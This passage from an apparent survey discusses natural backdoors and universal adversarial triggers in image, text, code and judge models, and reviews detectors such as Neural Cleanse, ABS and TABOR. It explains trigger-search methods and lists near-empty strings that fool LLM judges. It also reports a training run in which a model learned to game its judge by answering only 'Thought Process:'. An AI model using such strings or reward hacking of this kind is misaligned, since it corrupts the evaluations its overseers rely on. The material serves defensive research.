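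Two new experiments bear on the causes of natural backdoors. The original transfer test used only convolutional networks. For the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. But a trigger found on the transformer, which turned class 5 (dogs) into class 3 (cats), had an attack success rate of 80.40% on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50.

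The researchers attribute the difference to the triggers' appearance. The ResNet-50 trigger consists of seemingly random pixels, while the transformer's shows features of the target class. Some triggers did not transfer even though both models were trained on the same pictures, which weakens the case that the dataset is the main cause. The trigger that did transfer may look somewhat like a cat, in which case this particular dataset is not the cause.

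In the other new experiment, the researchers trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures. They made a patch for each model and tried it on the other two. The patches were all mostly blue, and their ASRs on the other models ranged from 80.90% to 96.30%. The researchers take this as evidence that similar data produce similar vulnerabilities. But any two of the random selections share about 80% of their pictures, so the models' training data differed little. Training on two separate collections of the same ten classes would be a better test.

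The new version also shows that finding natural triggers depends heavily on the search method, so a search that finds none may have used an unsuitable method. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun and Agarwal, 2020) presented a way to construct triggers that work as well as the planted one without knowing what the planted one is. A person helps pick out the pattern. When Tao and colleagues applied this method to a clean ImageNet model, the resulting triggers had ASRs of only about 2%.

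### Universal adversarial perturbations

Researchers were finding universal weaknesses in clean classifiers years before anyone called them natural backdoors. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint change *v* that, added to almost any photograph, alters the model's answer. They set two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

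The first keeps the change smaller than *ξ* by a chosen measure of size. In the second, *k̂*(*x*) is the label that the model gives to image *x*, and 1 − *δ* is the share of images whose label has to change.

Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of images one by one. If the current *v* does not alter an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does and adds it to *v*. If *v* is now too large, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats this process until *v* changes the labels of enough images.

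Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors used 10,000 training images and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images for VGG-16 and 93.7% for VGG-F, an older network. These fooling rates count any change of label, so they are not directly comparable with the 93.82% for the VGG16 patch, which counts only images that received one chosen label. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also changed the labels that each of the five other networks in the study gave to more than half of the images.

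To explain why one change works on so many images, the team examined the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with different labels. They computed the direction of the shortest path across the boundary for each image and found that these directions have a lot in common. A random change of a fixed length fooled the CaffeNet network on 10% of the images. A random change of the same length, built only from the 100 most important shared directions, fooled it on nearly 38%. Natural triggers may work because of the same shared directions. This explanation is compatible with the one based on features of the data, since the data help determine where the boundary lies, but it doesn't depend on finding a particular tag or texture in the training pictures.

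### Adversarial attacks under another name

The survey's natural backdoors could be seen as universal adversarial attacks under a more alarming name. Tao distinguishes the two partly by saying that a universal perturbation has no target label, but this is doubtful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations sent most images to a few "dominant labels", even though the algorithm did not target any particular label. Later work added explicit targets, and the 2024 version of the survey cites a paper called *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* alongside its claim that universal perturbations have no target label.

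The resemblance is closest for patches, where a natural backdoor is essentially the same thing as a universal, targeted adversarial patch. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) described visible stickers that make an ordinary classifier report a chosen class in almost any scene. When they put a sticker designed for the class "toaster" on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. According to *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a collection of such patches for testing classifiers, other researchers later developed universal patches that work only on images of certain classes. These correspond to the survey's triggers for a single victim class.

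To show that the two problems differ, Tao and colleagues tested a method that certifies a model's answers as safe from faint universal perturbations. It certified 66% of a digit classifier's answers and 41% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's, but none after they added natural patches to the inputs. However, its designers had already acknowledged that it does little against patches, and Brown's stickers would presumably defeat it too. The test therefore shows a difference between faint and conspicuous changes, but not between natural backdoors and adversarial patches.

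The same applies to their experiments with five ResNet-50 models that others had trained to resist faint changes. The models with weaker protection still had natural patches with ASRs above 70%. On the most strongly protected model, the search found only patches that exceeded the size limit, but that model's accuracy on ordinary images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one. More protection did not always help against triggers that change an image's style. Their ASR was 20% on a moderately protected model and 60% on a more strongly protected one.

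The survey's contribution is to show that clean models respond to colour styles, blended pictures and ripple patterns as well as to patches and faint noise. Research on universal perturbations has also broadened. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes perturbations against CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text, and these perturbations also work against other models and tasks. For an investigator who recovers a patch from a finished model, what the patch is called matters less than the fact that clean models have such patches too.

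### Triggers that replace half the picture

The composite triggers also raise the question of whether the survey's definition is too loose. Their ASR of 99.95% is the highest in the table, but the search can replace half of each image. Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because replacing half an image with content from another class is very likely to change a model's answer. In their example, the added half resembles part of an aeroplane. If a picture is half aeroplane and half car, a model that answers "aeroplane" has not clearly made a mistake.

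The search for natural triggers uses a size limit in place of human judgement, and that limit comes from the planted attack. For composite triggers, it is half of the image. The planted attack usually targets a third class. For example, when its trigger adds an aeroplane to a picture of a car, the poisoned model classifies the image as a cat, which no person would do. But the search for natural triggers allows the new half to show the target class itself, and a person might then agree with the model. A limit that is reasonable for the planted attack can therefore be too generous for natural triggers.

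Excluding the composite triggers would lower the total of 315, but every CIFAR-10 model would still have a patch with an ASR above 75%. The same doubt applies to some smaller triggers, such as the transformer's patch, which contains features of the target class. Researchers could resolve it by showing people the altered images and counting only the triggers that don't change how people classify them.

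## Trigger words and tokens in clean language models

In text, a trigger can be a single ordinary word. Tao and colleagues downloaded 14 clean language models, one of which classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They report that adding the word "tomatoes" flips this model's classification from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews in two collections, IMDB (25,000 reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (1,066). The percentage presumably covers only positive reviews, since a review that the model already considers negative cannot flip in this direction. All 14 models had a trigger of at most ten words with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%.

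The name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes is an obvious possible explanation, since people who dislike a film may mention its rating there. Confirming this would require counting how often the word appears in negative training reviews.

The team also found that the trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing" makes the same model classify negative reviews as positive. This example is less convincing because the model is responding to words that do express approval, much as the image classifiers responded to half a picture of the target class. The trigger still meets the four-property definition, since a person would probably read a scathing review as negative even with three words of praise in it.

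### Searching for words with the gradient

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had already shown how to find such words automatically. They looked for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input, and called them universal adversarial triggers. As with image patches, the search minimises the average loss for the target label over many inputs. It is harder with text because a word can't be adjusted gradually the way a pixel's brightness can.

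Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each of those numbers went up a little. Wallace and his co-authors use it to estimate the effect of replacing a word, which is much faster than running the model on every word in the vocabulary. For position *i* in the trigger, they look for the word whose embedding *e′* gives the lowest value of

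$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of the current word and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of inputs. As an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers, suppose the current word is at (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (−3, 1). Switching to a word at (0.6, 0.4) changes the two numbers by 0.4 and −0.1, so the loss should change by 0.4 × (−3) + (−0.1) × 1 = −1.3. For a word at (0.1, 0.1), the estimate is only −0.1, which makes it the worse replacement.

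The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" and replaces the words from left to right. Because the estimate of each candidate's loss is approximate, the program measures the actual loss for several of the most promising candidates at each position. It repeats the process on new batches until the trigger stops changing.

Wallace and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of film reviews. They barred sentiment words, which would probably have ruled out "compelling" and "refreshing". The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Even with the ten-word trigger, the model classified only 87% of positive reviews as negative, which would miss an ASR threshold of 90%.

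Such strings are easy to spot, and later work looked for triggers that read more naturally. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes one way to generate them, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment analysis. The fluency of a trigger phrase therefore doesn't prove that a person chose it.

### Words that give away the label

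Researchers have traced most of the triggers for one task, natural language inference, to the training data. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by putting one word in front of the hypothesis. With the word "nobody", one model classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The same word reduced accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50% in another model, which they had not used to search for triggers.

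The cause is how people wrote the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, explain that crowd workers received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many seem to have used the same tricks to save time. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats also appeared in contradictions, probably because so many photos showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The researchers call these patterns annotation artefacts.

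To measure how much the artefacts reveal, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not do the actual task without the premises, but it still found the correct label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Other datasets have this problem too. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

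Gururangan and colleagues identified the most telling words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\, p(class)}$$

The PMI is 0 if a word is equally common under all labels. With three equally common labels, it reaches its maximum of log 3, about 1.10, for a word that appears under only one of them. A word that occurs only once in the dataset would also get this maximum, so the researchers add 100 to every count. A word that appears in 50 contradictions and nowhere else then has adjusted counts of 150, 100 and 100, and a PMI of about 0.25. If it appears in 5,000 contradictions instead, its PMI is about 1.06.

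Wallace and colleagues used the same measure to check their triggers. They ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI and looked up ten trigger words for each target label. All ten that pushed models towards "contradiction" ranked in the top 3%, with "nobody" at the top. The match was weaker for the other labels. "Adoptive", a trigger for "neutral", ranked higher than only 27% of words.

They also reversed the test, picking words with a high PMI for "contradiction" and adding them to entailment pairs without any search. The word "no" reduced one model's accuracy on these pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. This is better evidence of a cause than the CIFAR-10 transfer test, because the researchers predicted the triggers from the training data alone. To settle the question, researchers would have to spread these words evenly over the three labels, retrain the model and check whether the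 triggers still work.

These words may not all meet the requirement of stable human perception. Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence makes it ungrammatical, but a reader might take it as a negation and agree that the pair is now a contradiction. Adding "championship" made one model label 98.40% of the entailment pairs neutral, and a reader might agree with that too, since the word adds something the premise does not mention. "Tv" is a better example because the word on its own does not negate anything.

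Artefacts of this kind explain much less about question-answering models. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from an accompanying paragraph. For "where" questions, they put "new york", surrounded by words the search had chosen, in front of the paragraph. The model they targeted then answered "new york" to 46.7% of the questions, compared with 16.9% when they added only the name. Some of the surrounding words often appear next to answers in the training data. But when the researchers built triggers from such words without a search, the best ones worked only slightly better than the answer alone.

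In a further experiment, the team cut every "where" question down to the single word "where?", and the trigger worked every time. The model seems to select a phrase of the right type in suitable surroundings and make little use of the rest of the question. This is also a shortcut, but counting which words go with which label could not have revealed it.

Wallace and colleagues also found a six-token string that made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. They developed the string on the smallest version of GPT-2, but it worked almost as often on a larger one. They call the string nonsensical, and its wording doesn't suggest a source in the training data.

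### Natural triggers in models of program code

More recently, Chen and colleagues looked for natural triggers in models that process program code. Their 44 scenarios covered models such as CodeBERT, StarCoder and GPT-3.5 and tasks such as detecting defects and repairing bugs. They found natural backdoors in many of the models, including the large ones, though these were less effective than planted backdoors. The models' internal representations of inputs with natural triggers were also hard to separate from those of ordinary inputs.

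The team examined how strongly features of the code correlate with particular labels in the training data, and separately varied seven aspects of the training procedure. They conclude that biased data can be one cause of natural backdoors and that the training procedure has little effect. But the triggers also transferred between models with the same architecture but different training datasets, so those datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Such models may start from the same pretrained weights and inherit a weakness from them.

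Triggers also carried over to models trained to imitate another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. An attacker who can only send queries to a model could therefore train a copy, search the copy for triggers and try them on the original.

### Near-empty answers that grading models accept

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models, and the grades often serve as rewards in training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in these judges when one of their training runs failed. The model in training was supposed to solve problems, and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each answer by comparing it with a reference solution. After a while, the first model stopped solving the problems. In a test on 5,000 problems, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:",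 and the judge accepted about 90% of its answers as correct. The model had learned to use this trigger in ordinary training because it was rewarded for it, and nobody had planted the trigger or searched for it.

Zhao and his co-authors then tested the weakness systematically with questions from five test sets, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects. The judge received a question, the reference answer and a response, and had to reply "yes" if the response matched the reference and "no" otherwise. The researchers instructed the general-purpose models to reply "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

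The researchers submitted one of ten strings in place of a real response. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of these is an answer, so every "yes" from a judge is an error. The table gives each judge's average error rate over the ten strings and five test sets, and its highest rate for a single string on a single set.

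| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

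The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. In the most susceptible judges, the strings come close to meeting the four-property definition of a backdoor. These judges grade ordinary answers well. On 500 real responses, LLaMA3-70B's agreement with human graders was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People would reject a colon as an answer to a mathematics problem, but these judges accept the same string on most questions.

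However, LLaMA3-70B may not be responding to particular strings at all. On the AIME set of competition problems, it accepted each of the ten between 61% and 95% of the time, and it accepted a blank space most often. It apparently fails whenever there is no real answer to check. The wording clearly matters for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where it accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tried phrases with a similar meaning, and "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on 50.0% of the same problems.

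The researchers suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. The two usually agree, so the judge outputs "yes". To test this, the researchers removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the reference and the response. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general sets. The explanation therefore fits arithmetic much better than open-ended questions, where something else must contribute to the errors.

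Asking the judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce errors. It lowered the average error rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general set, but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the opening sentence, which usually introduces the task without solving anything. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. After retraining on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B had an average error rate of 0.1% and a maximum of 2.9%. Its agreement with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90. None of the ten test strings was among the new examples.

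Most of the improvement probably came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, though, rather than the added fragments. Multi-sub RM, the same Qwen model trained on those examples alone, already had an average error rate of only 1.1%. The fragments mainly removed the remaining high error rates, such as 11.5% for a blank space on one of the general sets.

Judges that choose between two answers have similar weaknesses. In earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, adding short universal phrases to poor answers made language models much more likely to prefer those answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a simple check for a known trigger, which adds the trigger to the end of the prompt, leaves the two answers unchanged, and tests whether the model's preference reverses. The procedure treats a reversal as confirmation of a backdoor, but a reversal on one pair of answers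 does not show that the trigger works generally, and a clean model with a natural trigger would give the same result.

### Glitch tokens

Some strings disrupt a language model because it has hardly ever seen them. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text. The most common method starts with very small pieces and repeatedly merges those that often appear side by side. If a username appears thousands of times in that collection, it can become a single token. If the model's training data then leave out the web pages where the name appeared, the model never learns to use that token.

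When a glitch token appears in the input, a model may make things up or produce garbled text. Some glitch tokens are fragments left behind when the tokenizer merges shorter tokens into longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", and the shorter token hardly ever occurs by itself. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), named after the best-known glitch token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", presents a way to find these tokens automatically.

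The method relies on traces that missing training leaves in the weights. In many models, the embedding of an input token changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from a general shrinking of the weights that some training procedures apply. The embedding of an unused token therefore stays close to its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. A model's output layer has a second set of embeddings, which it uses to predict the next token. Training adjusts all of these at every step, and it pushes the tokens that are never the right prediction in a common direction. Land and Bartolo measure how close a token's output embedding *e*ᵢ is to that direction:

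$$1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

Here *u* is the average output embedding of tokens known to be unused, and a result near 0 means *e*ᵢ points in nearly the same direction as *u*.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They counted a suspected token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the suspicious embeddings did belong to tokens that rarely appeared in training. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, they confirmed 191, and 175 of those were among the most suspicious 2%.

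Models that share a vocabulary but not training data provide good evidence for this explanation. GPT-NeoX's vocabulary was built from the same dataset the model was trained on, and only ten of its tokens were confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, and it had more than 170. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary and had 200, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model that Land and Bartolo tested. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

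A glitch token is therefore almost the opposite of a shortcut. A model responds to "nobody" because it learned a strong association between that word and one label from its training data, but it mishandles "SolidGoldMagikarp" because it learned almost nothing about that token. The word "nobody" pushes predictions towards a known target label, while a glitch token mostly makes the output unpredictable, so it usually fails the requirement that a trigger lead to an intended output. If a rare token did produce the same wrong answer on many different inputs, a lack of training on that token would be a poor explanation by itself.

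### Strings without a known cause

Researchers can check the causes of both label artefacts and glitch tokens. With the training data, they can count how often a word accompanies each label and predict triggers before running the model. They can find glitch tokens from the weights and a few prompts. No comparable check exists for a string like "zoning tapping fiennes", which is known only because a search returned it. "Fiennes" may have appeared in a handful of negative training reviews, which would make the string partly an untraced label artefact. The string may also work because of the shape of the model's decision boundary, as universal perturbations of images seem to. "Found only by search" therefore describes what researchers know about a trigger, which could have either cause.

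Under Chen's narrower definition, "nobody" could count as a natural trigger, but it is unclear whether "zoning tapping fiennes" would. Either would count under Tao's definition if its attack success rate were high enough.

Label artefacts are the hardest of these to distinguish from an attack. The SNLI crowd workers accidentally tied the word "nobody" to one label, much as an attacker would deliberately tie a trigger word to a label, and a trained model may respond to both words in the same way.

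## How trigger reconstruction flags a clean model

An investigator who has only the finished model can look for a planted backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger, a technique called trigger inversion. But the search also finds natural triggers in clean models, and unless a later step rules them out, the detector wrongly reports an attack.

### The smallest mask for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), described a detector that several later ones build on. They assume that an attacker's trigger is small, so that people overlook it, and that it works on images of every class. Let |*T*| be the size of the trigger and *t* its target label. For any label *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images of all the other classes. Then

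$$s_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} s_i$$

The first part has to be true, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every image to *t*. The second part assumes that the other labels need a much larger change when nobody has planted a trigger for them. A small natural trigger for any of those labels makes this false. A small planted trigger guarantees a small *s*ₜ, but *s*ₜ can also be small in a model that nobody poisoned.

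Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as a possible target. Using the patch formula, it searches for the mask *m* and pattern *δ* that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, y_t\big)\right] + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term is the average loss for the target label over a set of clean images. The second penalizes the mask's size, ‖*m*‖₁, which is the sum of its values. A solid 4 × 4 pixel square has a size of 16, and a half-transparent one 8. The number *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. If *λ* is too low, the mask spreads over the image, and if it is too high, the trigger shrinks until it stops working. The program therefore adjusts *λ* during the search so that the trigger flips more than 99% of the images.

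The search finds a mask for almost every label of every model, because a large enough patch will always change the answer. Finding a trigger doesn't by itself prove that the model was poisoned, so Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes.

### The anomaly index

To find out whether one mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse takes the median size and calculates how far each mask is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

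$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the size of the mask found for label *i*. The factor 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse reports the model as poisoned if any label has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

In an invented example, a model with ten labels has mask sizes of 24, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75 and 78. The median is 69. The distances from it, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9 and 45, so the MAD is 5 and the scaled deviation is 5 × 1.4826, or about 7.4. The smallest mask has an index of 45 ÷ 7.4, or about 6.1, so Neural Cleanse reports the model as poisoned. An ordinary z-score for the same mask would be only about 2.6, because the 24 lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation but hardly changes the median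 or the MAD.

The calculation uses only the ten mask sizes. Suppose the label with the small mask is "horse". An attacker may have stamped a small logo on some training pictures and relabelled them as horses, or many of the horse pictures may have come with a copyright tag, as in PASCAL VOC. If a mark of size 24 is enough to make the model answer "horse", the median, the deviation, the index of 6.1 and the resulting report are the same in both cases.

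A mask doesn't have to be very small to be flagged. In this example, any mask below about 54, only 22% less than the median, would have an index above 2. The index also depends only on relative size. If all ten masks were a tenth of their size, every index would stay the same, and nine labels with tiny natural triggers would pass as normal. A clean model is therefore most likely to cause a false positive if one of its labels is much easier to reach than the others.

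Wang and his co-authors say that a label with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, and that a model with an index above 3 is more than 99.7% likely to be infected. These percentages are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of its centre. They are not the probability of an attack, which also depends on how common poisoned models are and how often clean models have one unusually small mask.

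### More labels, more chances of a false alarm

Each label gives the detector another opportunity to be wrong. In a normal distribution, roughly 2.5% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If that were the error rate for each label of a clean model, and the labels were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among *N* labels would be

$$1 - 0.975^N$$

This probability is 22% for ten labels and 66% for the 43 classes of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs that researchers often use to test detectors. A detector that also looks for triggers with a single victim class must check every pair of victim and target. Ten labels form 90 such pairs, which raises the probability to 90%.

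Real masks do not follow this calculation closely. Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models and found an index above 3 for all of them, while the clean versions stayed below 2. Two of the six came from the same clean original, so there were only five clean models. But one of those recognised 1,283 faces and had no flagged labels, when a rate of 2.5% per label would have produced about 32.

One reason may be that a mask's size cannot be negative, so the distribution of sizes is lopsided. If the median is 69 and the scaled deviation is 35, even a mask of size zero has an index of just under 2, so the detector cannot flag anything. The labels of one network are also not independent. The formula shows why having many labels is a risk, but it does not predict a particular detector's false-positive rate.

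In the poisoned version of the same face recogniser, Neural Cleanse flagged the attacker's target label and 23 others that nobody had attacked. Wang and his co-authors do not consider this a problem in practice, because the extra labels are more vulnerable than the rest and the user benefits from the warning. That is reasonable if the model is already poisoned, but in a clean model, one such label would be enough for the detector to report an attack.

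### The recovered pattern may not be the planted one

An investigator may not be able to recognise a false alarm by looking at the reconstructed trigger, because even in a poisoned model it can differ from the planted one. In four of Wang's poisoned models, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, and the search found a similar pattern in the same place. But in one of these, a face recogniser, the recovered mask had a size of 171, compared with 576 for the planted square. The other two models had triggers designed to excite particular neurons, and the recovered masks were in different places from the planted triggers and less than a fifth of their size (311 instead of 3,481, and 574 instead of 3,598).

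All the recovered triggers had attack success rates (ASRs) above 97.5%, so they worked about as well as the planted ones. Wang and colleagues explain that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes pixels the backdoor does not need. A model can therefore have a backdoor even if the recovered pattern looks odd and no attacker would choose it.

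The search can also miss the planted trigger and find a natural one for the same label. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, poisoned a CIFAR-10 classifier so that a yellow rectangle made it classify images as "airplane". When they ran Neural Cleanse on that label, it produced a pattern close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something that looked like part of a wing the other 40%, depending on the random values that started the search. For the label "deer", which nobody had attacked, the pattern resembled an antler.

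### ABS starts from single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) tries to avoid such natural features by first examining the neurons inside the network. It is named after the medical technique of stimulating brain cells with a current and observing the response. ABS assumes that a successful attack leaves at least one compromised neuron that can by itself push almost any input towards the target label.

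The program runs the model on one clean image per label. It then varies the activation of one neuron at a time, holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. For each label, it takes the smallest increase across all the images, because a compromised neuron should raise its target label's score on every input. It ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest increases. A neuron for a feature that several classes share, such as wheels, would raise several labels' scores and rank low.

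For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS searches for a trigger that activates the neuron strongly, hardly affects others in the same layer, and covers a limited area. Liu and his co-authors expect this search to fail for an ordinary neuron, since most parts of an image affect many neurons together. ABS then tests the trigger on images that the search did not use, and treats the model as poisoned if a neuron's trigger has an exceptionally high ASR compared with the triggers for 100 randomly chosen neurons. ABS judges a trigger mainly by how well it works, whereas Neural Cleanse judges it by size.

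In tests on 177 poisoned and 144 clean models, most of the triggers that ABS reconstructed from poisoned models had an attack success rate (ASR) between 90% and 100%. The highest ASR among the clean CIFAR-10 models was 80% for two of the four architectures and 60% for the others. These CIFAR-10 percentages are coarse because each model has only ten images, one per label. The successful triggers from clean models resembled antlers and caused the network to classify images as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and Liu and colleagues conclude that some clean models rely on antlers so heavily that they act much like a planted trigger.

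They stress that only two of the 20 clean models with the VGG architecture reached an ASR of 80%, and that most were below 65%. Within each dataset, the clean and poisoned models were well separated. But a single threshold would not have worked for all datasets, because the lowest ASR for a poisoned model, a traffic-sign detector, was 77%, below the 80% for the clean models with the antler trigger. An investigator who examines one unfamiliar model doesn't know what score is normal for that kind of model.

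Liu and his co-authors used ABS to scan 30 models from a public collection whose history they did not know, and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. ABS could detect the behaviour but not identify who, if anyone, had caused it. In their survey, Tao and colleagues counted such detections as natural backdoors because they trusted the models' sources.

### TABOR adds assumptions about the attacker

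Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the search for a mask and pattern but tried to steer it away from natural triggers. They regard false alarms as triggers of "trojan backdoors naturally existing" and aim to report only planted ones. To learn how natural and planted triggers differ, they trained a clean and a poisoned traffic-sign classifier and examined the triggers that the ordinary search produced.

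Some of the unwanted triggers were very large, and others were scattered pixels. A few were compact and reasonably sized but covered the sign itself. TABOR therefore adds four penalties to the search. Two penalise large and scattered triggers. The third applies if the model cannot recognise the image with the area under the trigger removed, which suggests that the trigger was hiding the main object. The fourth favours triggers that produce the target label on their own, so that the search drops pixels that contribute nothing.

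TABOR also replaces the size of the mask with a broader score:

$$A = \log\frac{\|F\|_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)} - \log a_{\text{att}} - \log a_{\text{crop}} - \log a_{\text{exp}}$$

*F* is a map with a 1 for every pixel in the trigger and a 0 everywhere else, and *d* is the width of the image, so the first term is the share of the image that the trigger covers. In the second term, *s*(*F*) counts the borders between trigger pixels and their neighbours outside the trigger. A solid block of 4 × 4 pixels inside an image has 16 such borders, while 16 isolated pixels have 64, so scattering the pixels raises the score by log 4, or about 1.4. The other three terms are the ASR, the model's accuracy after removal of the trigger, and the success rate of the trigger's important features on their own. A low score means a small, compact and effective trigger that leaves the main object visible.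 TABOR then looks for a label with an abnormally low score, again using the MAD.

In Guo and his co-authors' tests, Neural Cleanse reported a clean model as poisoned and TABOR did not. But the main comparison included only one clean model for traffic signs and one for ImageNet, too few to estimate a false-positive rate. In poisoned models, TABOR usually flagged extra labels. Guo's team considers this harmless, much as Wang's team did, because the model was poisoned and TABOR also found the real target.

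TABOR's penalties rely on the assumption that a trigger is a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image, because a patch in the middle might cover something important. The yellow square in the original stop-sign attack doesn't fit that description, since it was on the sign itself. The copyright tag on the PASCAL horses fits it well, because it is small, sits at the bottom of the picture, and leaves the horse visible. If a clean network depended on that tag as strongly as the older Fisher-vector model did, TABOR's penalties would do little to steer the search away from it.

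### K-Arm checks the opposite direction

Searching every pair of labels is slow as well as prone to false alarms. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model in 15 hours. A faster version runs a few steps for each label and continues only with the most promising ones, but the real target may still have a large mask at that point and be dropped.

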